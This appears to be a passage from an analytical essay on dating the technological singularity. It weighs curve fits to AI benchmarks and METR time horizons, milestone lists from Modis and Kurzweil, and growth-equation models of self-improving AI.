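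The three waves have midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024, and ceilings of about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. Jin and colleagues conclude that AI was developing fastest around 2024 and that the present wave will fade around 2035 to 2040 without a fundamental breakthrough. Counts of AI research papers from 2008 to 2023 give similar dates. The researchers argue that the singularity is therefore unlikely in the foreseeable future.

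The sum of three curves fits the counts much better than a single exponential does, as expected, because a single exponential can't reproduce the two slumps in the middle. The better fit shows that AI has come in waves, but not that the present wave has passed its midpoint. The data stop in 2023, so the peak in 2024 was a prediction.

The condition about a breakthrough matters even more. A perfect fit to the first two waves alone would have predicted about 80 notable systems in total, but the third wave alone has an estimated ceiling twenty times as high. The model cannot predict a fourth wave, so it can only describe what would happen without one.

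Neither measure is a good guide to capability. A count of systems gives a weak language model the same weight as one that can do a week's work. Developers might release fewer systems because each is more expensive, even if the new ones were improving faster than ever. The number of papers measures how active researchers are. The fit for papers on language processing puts their fastest growth in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT that November brought far more people into the field. Jin and colleagues also show that the share of people who use the internet is levelling off, which they treat as a future limit on training data. But like a market share, that figure can't exceed 100%, so it would have to level off even if users produced more data every year.

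### Why test scores flatten

The same problem affects many benchmarks that researchers use to compare AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. Scores tend to rise slowly, then quickly, and then slowly again as they approach 100%.

This S-shape can appear even when ability is rising steadily. Suppose that a model with ability a takes a test with difficulty d, and that its score is

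100/(1 + e^(−(a − d))) percent

The formula is a logistic curve that caps test scores at 100% but does not cap ability. In the table, ability rises by one unit every year without limit. One test has a difficulty of 2 and the other a difficulty of 7.

| Year | Ability | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 12% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 88% | 5% |
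| 6 | 6 | 98% | 27% |
| 8 | 8 | 99.8% | 73% |
| 10 | 10 | 99.97% | 95% |

Ability rose by the same amount every year, but between years 4 and 8 someone who saw only the easier test would think progress had nearly stopped, and someone who saw only the harder one would think it had taken off. When nearly every model gets nearly every question right, researchers call the benchmark saturated, which means only that they need harder questions.

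A score could also flatten because the models had stopped improving. To tell the difference, researchers have to give the same models a harder test and see whether their scores on it still rise.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with no fixed maximum. Its researchers estimate how long human experts take to do various software tasks, and then give the tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon, as METR defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the length of task that it is predicted to complete half the time. If h is the horizon and t is the time a human needs, METR assumes that the chance of success is

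1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 20% of four-hour tasks.

METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers fitted an exponential curve but noted that the start of any logistic curve would look much the same. Without signs of levelling off, they considered it essentially impossible to predict when, or whether, the horizon would plateau.

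In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) saw signs that growth was already leveling off. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that had led the field, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so growth would already have been slowing. It fitted the data much more closely than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340.

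That comparison favours the logistic, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted their curve by minimising errors in the horizon itself, so the few models with the longest horizons almost entirely determine the fit. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally at any length. The choice of scale can determine whether there is an inflection point. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Chess ratings are logarithms of a measure of playing strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially on that measure.

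Ge and colleagues' curve also gave a forecast that people could check almost immediately. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. Models released around June 2025, when the curve reached that point, had horizons of less than two hours, so the ceiling was less than four. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and METR estimated about twelve for its successor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 was above the ceiling before Ge and colleagues published, but their data did not include it.

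They also proposed a model with two logistic curves, one for the basic abilities of language models and one for reasoning, which developers began to train explicitly in 2024. The overall horizon depends on the product of the two. When several logistic curves are multiplied, growth is exponential at first, slows as each component levels off, and stops after the last one does. In their fit, basic abilities passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. Progress would then level off unless there was another breakthrough.

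This amounts to Kurzweil's series of paradigms, but with no guarantee that another will follow. The two-part model and METR's exponential gave similar forecasts until about July 2026. Ge and colleagues presented their two-part model as a plausible alternative rather than a firm prediction, and asked others to test both models as new data came in.

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Its full title includes a warning that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The increase from five hours to a forty-hour week amounts to three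 doublings in about a year. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign of the plateau.

This doesn't show that growth will stay exponential. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis posted on an online forum, compares four curves for the rise in ability, including one with a ceiling. All four fit the data from the AI models then available about equally well. On one curve, the horizon reaches 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033. On a faster-growing curve, it gets there between mid-2028 and early 2032. On the curve with a ceiling, it almost never reaches even one month. The analyst also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity, but the data hardly changed the range of dates initially assumed for the singularity.

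The estimates are least certain for the best models, which matter most for finding a ceiling. METR had few very long tasks and often had only guessed how long a person would need. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. An S-curve at its midpoint is half as high as the early exponential predicts, and that gap would fit easily inside this interval. METR (2026) also found that its results depended more on the method of analysis as models came close to completing all the tasks. Correcting one error lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, but had less effect on older ones. When such a benchmark saturates, the estimated horizon becomes uncertain instead of levelling off.

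The shape of the curve also depends on how the time horizon is defined. Because people often fail at long tasks too, the forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with the success rate of METR's human testers rather than with a fixed 50%. Super-exponential growth has more support on that measure. In principle, a horizon defined this way could become infinite even if the machine were limited in every other way.

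Progress on tasks with checkable answers also may not carry over to other work. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new tests for AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Ord's suggestion that performance may level off where training has no automatic check, but low scores at one date don't establish a plateau, since models once scored close to zero on long software tasks too.

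Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on METR's chart with figures from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections did. If this continues, AI may improve more slowly on real work than on benchmark tasks, and possibly level off at a lower ceiling, but four months is too short a period to tell.

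A forecaster can also look for a reason growth would slow, before any slowdown shows in the data. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. It attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers could increase their spending on this training very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budget, but not once it had become a large part. The post therefore predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, since horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. If it does come, growth will probably fall to a lower rate rather than stop, because horizons were already rising before developers relied on this kind of training.

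## Dating the singularity from historical milestones

Records of AI performance go back only a few years, but some writers have tried to date the singularity from a much longer record, the history of the universe. They list major events, measure the gaps between them, and work out when the gaps will stop shrinking or shrink to nothing. "Singularity" here means the limit of accelerating change, so a date found this way doesn't show whether machines will outperform humans.

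### Twenty-eight milestones

The best-known list comes from Modis, who argues that exponential trends always turn into S-curves. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he collected 302 dates from thirteen sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, the Encyclopaedia Britannica, a list that the biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer drew up for him, and one that Modis compiled himself. He grouped the dates into 28 clusters, which he called canonical milestones. The first is the Big Bang. The last three are modern physics with the car, radio and aeroplane (around 1900), nuclear energy with DNA and the transistor (around 1950), and the internet with the sequencing of the human genome (around 1995).

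Modis wanted to know how much complexity each milestone had added to the world. Since complexity has no agreed unit, he worked from the gaps. He defined a milestone's importance as

importance = complexity added × time until the next milestone

and assumed that all 28 were equally important. If I is their shared importance and ΔT the time until the next milestone, the complexity added is

ΔC = I/ΔT

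The complexity a milestone adds is calculated from the inverse of the gap before the next one, not measured independently. A milestone followed by a gap of 50 years therefore adds twice as much complexity as one followed by a gap of 100 years. The calculation gives no value for the latest milestone, because nobody knows when the next one will come.

He then fitted two curves, using each milestone's position in the sequence instead of its calendar year. On the exponential curve, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before. On the logistic curve, total complexity follows an S-curve, so the amount added per milestone follows a bell shape that peaks around 1990.

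The first curve is exponential in the number of milestones but hyperbolic in calendar time. On this curve, the gaps between milestones after 1995 last 13.4 years, then 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on. Infinitely many of these gaps fit into about 25 years, so the curve has a finite-time singularity around 2020. On the logistic curve, the next three gaps last 38, 45 and 69 years.

Modis preferred the logistic curve to the exponential partly because it fitted better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%. The lower figure means roughly that, if the exponential were correct, random errors would produce a fit at least this poor 30% of the time, which is no reason to reject it. Neither figure is the probability that its curve is right. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) admitted that there were too many uncertainties to take the fits seriously.

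Modis also rejected the exponential curve on grounds of common sense, because it implied that anyone still alive in 2026 would have seen "all the change that can ever take place". This argument is better than his other one, but the logistic curve also conflicts with common sense. Because that curve is symmetrical, Modis concluded that the universe will end in roughly another 15 billion years, and the date of the internet is weak evidence for that conclusion.

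### Kurzweil's chart

Kurzweil used the same milestones to support the opposite conclusion. He plotted the gap after each event against the time since it happened, using logarithmic scales on which each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line, from the two billion years between the first life and cells with nuclei to the fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Kurzweil took the line as evidence of smooth, continual acceleration, which fits his law of accelerating returns.

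The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked many of the early events arbitrarily. Kurzweil answers this kind of criticism with another chart, which combines fifteen lists from different sources and shows much the same line. This is a fair reply to the charge that he chose events to suit himself, but the lists are not independent. Modis, who had collected nearly all of them, complained in his 2006 review that two drew heavily on the other twelve, and that the one Kurzweil added was an average of thirteen others. Apart from Modis's own list, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century. The most recent gaps between events, which matter most for any forecast, therefore depend largely on one man's choices.

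Kurzweil's chart also stopped about thirty years before he published it. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by then. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend such a line, since a logarithmic scale of years before the present can't continue into the future. He said the chart showed only that change had accelerated in the past.

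Kurzweil is right about the future, but Drum had extended the line only through years that had already happened. If the pattern was real, it should have held for those years too. Still, Kurzweil's reply means that his date of 2045 doesn't come from the chart. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, it comes largely from extrapolating trends in computer hardware and guessing how much computation it would take to disrupt society.

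### Which milestones arrived?

Modis later checked his two curves against events. His 2020 update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* reported that the exponential implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024), which grew out of a 2021 talk, raised the number of missing milestones to five. The two counts are consistent, because the same curve gives 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, which makes three milestones up to 2018 and five up to 2021 (he rounds the first date differently in the two papers). Counting missing milestones soon becomes meaningless, because by 2022 the curve requires a new one every six days.

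The logistic put the next milestone in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. (The 2002 paper has 2038 and 2083, because Modis counted from 2000 instead of from the last milestone in 1995.)

The failed curve was Modis's, but Kurzweil also claims that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade, and his charts treat milestones like these as paradigm shifts. If the internet was the only one in the 45 years after 1950, that doubling implies about eight more by 2026. It would be hard to name eight developments since 1995 that match the internet.

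The trouble with this method is that people can choose milestones to fit the exponential trend. Someone could preserve the trend by nominating the smartphone for 2008, gene editing for 2015, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) for 2018 and mRNA vaccines for 2020. Modis argued that true milestones don't have to be searched for, since people saw the significance of the internet as it spread and that of nuclear energy well beforehand. But experts can look at the same history and expect very different things. Boyer's list ended with two future milestones, which Modis left out of his analysis. In the first, human activities devastate other species and the environment, and in the second, humans disappear.

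In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) accepts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a new milestone, comparable to the internet. AI was already his leading candidate for the milestone that the logistic predicted for 2033, so in his view the predicted event came ten years early. The new study covers only human history, beginning with the domestication of fire. It reduces 128 entries, 25 of which ChatGPT supplied and Modis edited, to 14 milestones, and forecasts the next one around 2050.

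AI has a good claim to a place on such a list because by late 2026 it could finish software tasks that take a person a week, but it is much less clear whether the advances of 2022 to 2026 amount to one milestone or several. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) counts AI, big data and social media as a single milestone. In 2012, when an acquaintance suggested adding Facebook to the list, Modis wondered whether anyone would remember it in a thousand years. If another historian counted chatbots in 2023 and AI that does original research in 2026 as separate milestones, the three-year gap would give chatbots nearly nine times as much complexity as the peak of Modis's curve, and the curve would no longer be bell-shaped.

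Even by Modis's own count, change is still speeding up. In his new list, the gap before the internet was 46 years and the gap before AI was 28. He expects the next gap to be 27 to 29 years and later ones to be longer. This slowdown is entirely a forecast, because none of the gaps he has measured lies beyond the peak of his curve. His estimate of the peak has also moved, from around 1990 in the first study to roughly 2015 in the new one. He describes the method as heuristic rather than precise, which seems right.

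### A pattern that memory could produce

The way people remember the past could explain much of the shape of both curves. Suppose important events happen at a steady rate, but people remember fewer of them the further back they look. One person's list might contain these five events.

| Time since the event | Gap to the next event on the list |
| --- | --- |
| 16 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 |
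| 1 | not yet known |

The gap between each event and the next is always half the age of the earlier event, so the points form a straight line on a chart like Kurzweil's. If the last event happened one unit of time ago and the pattern continued, the next events would have happened half a unit ago, then a quarter, then an eighth, with infinitely many before today. This looks like runaway acceleration, although the true rate never changed.

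Someone who lived 100 units earlier and remembered things in the same way would list different events, but these would also be 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units old. Their line would be just as straight and would converge on their own time.

The effect doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If the chance of remembering an event is inversely proportional to its age, the density of remembered events at age x is k/x for some constant k. The expected number between ages a and 2a is then

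k ln(2a) − k ln(a) = k ln 2

which is the same for every a. The last ten to twenty years get as many entries as the period from one to two billion years ago.

Modis's milestones match this pattern closely. From the Big Bang to 1950, each one is on average 2.1 times as old as the next, and 2.1 is also the growth factor of his exponential curve. But the way he sorted the dates may have strengthened the pattern, because he grouped them into time intervals whose lengths are proportional to their age. If every interval contains at least a few dates, this grouping alone will produce milestones with roughly the same spacing.

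Kevin Kelly raised the objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, arguing that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn Kurzweil's chart in 1800, it would have shown a singularity in 1800. This assumes that Franklin would have drawn up his own list of events that seemed momentous to him, as he presumably would have. Kurzweil gave Kelly the same answer he gave Drum, that the chart shows past acceleration and nobody should extend it. That doesn't meet the objection, because memory might have produced the apparent acceleration in the past.

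The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found a pattern of this kind and then argued against it. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber (2006) counted back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. Writing and the first high civilisations come 64 lifetimes before that date, the first steam engines and the Enlightenment four, the first commercial computers one, and the personal computer and the web half a lifetime. Each interval in the series is half as long as the one before. The next date was 2020, and Schmidhuber (2007) predicted in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* that many computers would by then have much more raw computing power than human brains. Because this was a forecast about hardware and did not name a historic event, an admirer of the pattern could now assign large language models to that date, but the COVID-19 pandemic would fit it equally well.

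Schmidhuber warned that he might have noticed the patterns that suited him, because he was born in 1963 and very much wanted to see 2040. He illustrated the mistake with an imaginary historian in 1525. Printing reached the West around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that, so the historian could expect the intervals to keep halving and history to converge in 1540. Schmidhuber suggested that people may give equal space in memory to longer and longer stretches of the past. He noted that Kurzweil's use of fifteen lists does not correct for this, because the historians are all contemporaries and presumably share the bias.

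Modis admitted in 2012 that fading memory would be enough to explain the exponential pattern. In 2025 he replied that people are unlikely to forget the most important events. He added that his forecasts depend mainly on the milestones since the Renaissance, a period short enough for historians to remember them all.

This reasonably answers the charge of forgetting, but historians can also make the past seem less eventful by lumping events together. Modis's milestone for the years around 1900 combines 19 entries, and its label covers electricity, the telephone, radio, the car and the aeroplane. The transistor, the internet and AI are three separate milestones, although a historian in the year 3000 might well call them all "the computer". Merging the three would remove most of the recent crowding.

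Researchers could test whether memory produces the pattern by collecting lists of great events from histories written in, say, 1600, 1750 and 1900. If it does, each list should converge on its author's own time. If change really is accelerating towards the twenty-first century, the older lists should converge there too.

Estimates of world output over the past ten thousand years show much faster growth in recent centuries. This is evidence of acceleration that doesn't depend on which inventions people find memorable. But a forecaster can't date the singularity from a list of milestones, because the list doesn't measure how much faster things are changing.

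### Other lists, other dates

Forecasters who use other milestones get other dates. The astronomer Gerald Hawkins, in his 1983 book *Mindsteps to the Cosmos*, described five "mindsteps", or sudden changes in how people understand the universe. The intervals between them shrank, and his equation put the next steps in 2021, 2045 and 2051, with a limit in 2053. Five data points hardly test such an equation, because the forecaster chooses three values to fit them: the limit, the first interval and the rate of shrinking. Also, no change in 2021 seems comparable to the Copernican revolution.

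The anthropologist Robert Aunger tried to avoid arguments about which milestones are important by dividing the history of the universe at the transitions to systems that manage greater flows of energy. This physical criterion is less subjective, but it may not suit a forecast about AI, whose effects don't depend mainly on how much power it uses.

LePoire's logistic curve for physics has its midpoint in 1925, so on that measure progress was fastest a century ago. In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner found an even earlier peak, in 1873, by taking more than 7,000 innovations from a published history of science and technology and dividing the number in each period by the world's population. But there were more than four times as many people in 2005 as in 1873, so the number of innovations a year could have quadrupled while the rate per person fell. A long list may also undercount recent innovations,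 the opposite of a short list's bias, because compilers need time to recognise minor ones.

Modis also tried his method on thirteen evolutionary transitions chosen by another writer, Richard Coren, and got a logistic curve that peaked around 1860. He called this exceptionally good agreement with his own date of 1990. The 130-year difference is small on a scale of 15 billion years, but it is too large to ignore when forecasting whether change will slow down in this century.

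| Dating | What it follows | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modis, using Coren's list | 13 evolutionary transitions | Peak around 1860 |
| Huebner | Innovations per person | Peak in 1873 |
| LePoire | How complete physics is | Midpoint in 1925 |
| Modis 2002, logistic | 28 milestones | Peak around 1990 |
| Modis 2025, logistic | 14 human milestones | Peak around 2015 |
| Modis 2002, exponential | 28 milestones | Limit around 2020 |
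| Schmidhuber | Halving intervals | Limit in 2040 |
| Hawkins | Five mindsteps | Limit in 2053 |

Some of these differing results are compatible, since physics could mature long before computing does, and innovation per person could fall while total innovation rises. But anyone who wants a single date for technology as a whole has to choose which series represents it, and the data don't favour any of them. Even Modis's 28 milestones alone give two dates. In one fit, change peaks in 1990 and then slows, and in the other it becomes infinite in 2020. The fits are too similar to decide between them.

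Each peak in his three logistic fits also falls just before the end of its list, at milestone 27.9 of 28, 13.7 of 14, and 12.8 of 13. One likely reason is that people hesitate to call something a milestone until time has shown its importance, so the last gaps on a list can't keep shrinking as the earlier ones did.

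## Whether self-improving AI could grow without bound in a finite time

An intelligence explosion would provide a reason for progress to speed up, which a list of milestones can't. If machines designed better machines, the pace of progress would depend on earlier progress. In some models this feedback is so strong that machine capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Hardly anyone expects that to happen literally, but the models show what would have to be true for growth to come close to it.

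### Good's argument, one step at a time

I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would outdo people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could produce successors superior to itself. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The argument doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine, but it is conditional, so we can suppose that someone has. Design is indeed an intellectual activity, but a better machine takes more than design. A new kind of chip needs a factory, and a new way of training AI needs experiments, which may take weeks however clever the experimenter is.

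Good's next step relies on comparing the machine with "any man", but designing an AI system takes a team. A machine that beats every individual engineer might still do worse than the hundreds of engineers who built it, and then it couldn't design its own successor unaided. Running many copies of the machine would probably close this gap.

Even if every machine can design a better one, an explosion doesn't follow. Suppose the first machine has a capability of 1 and its successors reach 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, each gain being half the one before. Every machine is better than its designer, but none reaches 2. Or suppose the gains stay equal but each takes twice as long as the last: one year, then two, then four. Only six improvements would come in the first century. An explosion requires gains that stay large enough and come quickly enough, and Good's argument doesn't show that they would.

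### Diminishing returns

*Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, by the computer scientist Ed Felten, is the first in a series of sceptical posts from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Felten treats the singularity as a claim about how fast machine intelligence will grow. He sees no theoretical reason to expect infinite growth, and he adds that exponential growth needn't be explosive. A savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially, but slowly.

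His main objection, in the second post from Princeton CITP, is that designing machines might be like computer chess. For more than thirty years computers became exponentially faster and chess algorithms improved at a similar rate, but the ratings of the best programs rose in a nearly straight line. If machine design followed the same pattern, the speed of improvement would be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. A machine a thousand times as intelligent as the first would improve only three times as fast as one ten times as intelligent. Intelligence at time T would then grow roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line.

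Felten finds such diminishing returns very plausible but says that nobody can know. He concludes that Good was wrong to write "unquestionably", and that people who expect an explosion must explain why machine design would differ from chess. The philosopher David Thorstad similarly argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis lack support. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, he relies partly on a 2022 finding by Thompson and colleagues that exponential improvements in hardware led to only linear gains in performance.

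Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, in their 2011 reply to Kurzweil, gave a reason why returns might diminish, which they called the "complexity brake". In the extracts on *Existential risk from AI*, they argue that as scientists understand a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step takes more work. They thought this would hold back AI because nobody could write the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of human cognition. Good had started from much the same premise, that the designer of an ultraintelligent machine would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both.

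*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes Kurzweil's answer that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, but the genome specifies its design in only tens of millions of bytes. The brain must therefore repeat the same patterns, and he estimates that the cortex contains about a billion pattern-recognising units. This limits how long a description of the brain's design has to be, but a design with a short description can still be hard to understand. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, yet people have studied the game for centuries without exhausting it.

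He also compared technology to a gas, which obeys precise laws as a whole even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. In the same way, the overall trend in computing can be regular even though single projects are not. The comparison is not very close, because one discovery can change what every other researcher does next, whereas the way gas molecules behave doesn't change over time.

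AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* points out that Allen offers only qualitative evidence, which can't show that progress will be too slow to reach a given point by a given date. It also identifies three routes to human-level AI in his argument, which are understanding the brain, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Developers have since taken the third route much further than Allen expected, by training large neural networks whose workings they only partly understand. So Allen's "complexity brake" did not slow progress where he thought it would. It might still slow AI research itself, if each improvement in AI is harder to find than the one before.

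### The returns exponent

Whether feedback outruns diminishing returns is a question about quantities, and the usual equation for it is

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the capability of AI, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and r is the returns exponent. Doubling A multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^r, which is about 1.4 if r is 0.5, 2 if r is 1, and about 2.8 if r is 1.5.

When A starts at 1, the solution for any r other than 1 is

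A = [1 − (r − 1)kt]^(−1/(r − 1))

If r is above 1, the bracket reaches zero at t = 1/((r − 1)k), and A becomes infinite. The table uses k = 0.5 per year.

| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 12 | 148 | no value |

In all three columns, better machines improve faster than worse ones, as Good expected, and capability has no upper limit, but only the last column has a finite-time singularity. After a year the three are still close together, so early measurements of capability would have to be quite accurate to tell them apart.

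Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, calculates a date for the singularity by assuming that r is 2 once machines take over the engineering of computers. Until then, human engineers double computer performance every 18 months, in line with Moore's law. If human intelligence is 100 times the machines' starting level, the machines match it after ten years and take over. Their capability becomes infinite about 2.2 years later.

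The date depends only weakly on the assumed level of human intelligence. If that level is 1,000 times the starting level, the singularity comes only about five years later, because machines grow exponentially until they reach it. The date depends much more on the exponent r. With an exponent of 1.1 and the same growth rate at the moment of takeover, capability would become infinite about 22 years after the takeover, and with an exponent of 1 it never would. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the exponent can't be estimated from growth before the takeover, since any steady growth rate fits any of these equations with a suitable k. The evidence would have to come from machines that start to speed up research before they match people.

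### Where the exponent comes from

Recent models derive r from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord's paper of August 2026, writes it as

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, reflects duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers working at the same time make progress only about 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β, which is above zero, reflects ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the group of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts its percentage growth rate by 29%. Allen's complexity brake would appear in this equation as a large β.

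With a fixed number of researchers, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributed the exponential growth of the past to exponential growth in the number of researchers.

Automated research changes this, because better software means more researchers. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, and C for the amount of computing power devoted to research. If AI can do the research as well as people can, the amount of research labour is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

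dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays constant, this is the earlier equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is larger than β, that is, when the benefit of extra researchers exceeds the growing difficulty of their work. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2. If β is 1 instead, r is 0.7 and the feedback gradually weakens.

Records of human research can provide an estimate of λ/β. When research effort and efficiency both grow steadily, Jones's equation implies that the percentage growth rate of efficiency is λ/β times that of effort. So if efficiency has been growing faster than effort, λ is larger than β. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, compares the two growth rates and concludes that efficiency has probably grown faster, though both rates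 are hard to measure.

Holding C constant makes the argument harder to dismiss, because an explosion in software alone wouldn't have to wait for new chip factories. But Forethought notes that a fixed stock of computers can still run only so many experiments at once, and that training each new generation of AI may take months. It answers that more efficient algorithms can speed up both.

This model differs from Good's idea in that the number of researchers grows rapidly while each stays as clever as before, since A measures efficiency. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as a rough lower bound, because the machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent if that were a better use of their time. A critic could answer that the number of researchers may not limit progress, because if research needs a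 new kind of idea, a million more researchers of the same kind might not find it.

### The population equation that failed

Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment under Princeton CITP's first post. He pointed out that over the very long run, the population growth rate rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%, and that most measures of human output followed the same pattern.

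Michael Kremer's population model, in which more people means more inventors, explains why this might happen. In Sandberg's notation, L is population, A is technology, and output is proportional to (AL)^(1 − α), where α is between 0 and 1. If output per person stays at subsistence and technology follows dA/dt = BLA, where B is a constant, then

dL/dt = [B(1 − α)/α]L²

This is the earlier equation with an exponent of 2, so the population becomes infinite at a finite date. Kremer tested the model on historical estimates and found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size.

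In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted nearly the same curve to two thousand years of population estimates. Their curve reached an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive on that day. The equation had described population well over a very long period, but it stopped fitting around 1970, when the population's growth rate began to fall.

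Von Foerster's equation failed because the feedback between output and population broke down. In Kremer's model, people turn extra output into extra people, but in the twentieth century richer families had fewer children and spent more on each of them. Inventions kept coming without a matching increase in inventors. Supporters of an intelligence explosion can argue that AI would restore the feedback, since a company that wants more AI researchers can run more copies. This is a good reason to take the exponent seriously, but the equation's failure shows that a feedback can hold for thousands of years and then weaken within a generation, for reasons that the equation leaves out.

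Sandberg mentions Sergei Kapitsa's later version of the population model, which accounts for the time human reproduction takes. This limit removes the infinity, and the model instead has an inflection point around the year 2000. Ord's main argument about AI is similar.

### Growth between exponential and infinite

Since every exponent above 1 gives a singularity, it is easy to assume that growth which keeps speeding up must be heading for one. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation dA/dt = kA^r. If

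dA/dt = A log A

the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, but A is finite at every date.

The difference is how long each doubling takes. When r is 1.5 and k is 0.5, the first doubling takes about 1.17 years and each later one takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. When growth follows A log A, the doublings also get shorter, but more slowly, with the nth taking about 1/n units of time. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually passes any number, so infinitely many doublings cannot fit into a finite time.

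For a general rule dA/dt = f(A), each small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these small times:

T = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

Suppose an AI's capability A grows at a rate f(A) that is always positive. Capability becomes infinite in a finite time if the integral of 1/f(A), from the starting capability to infinity, is finite. The integral is infinite when f(A) = A log A but finite when f(A) = A(log A)², so a small difference in the growth rate can determine whether there is a singularity.

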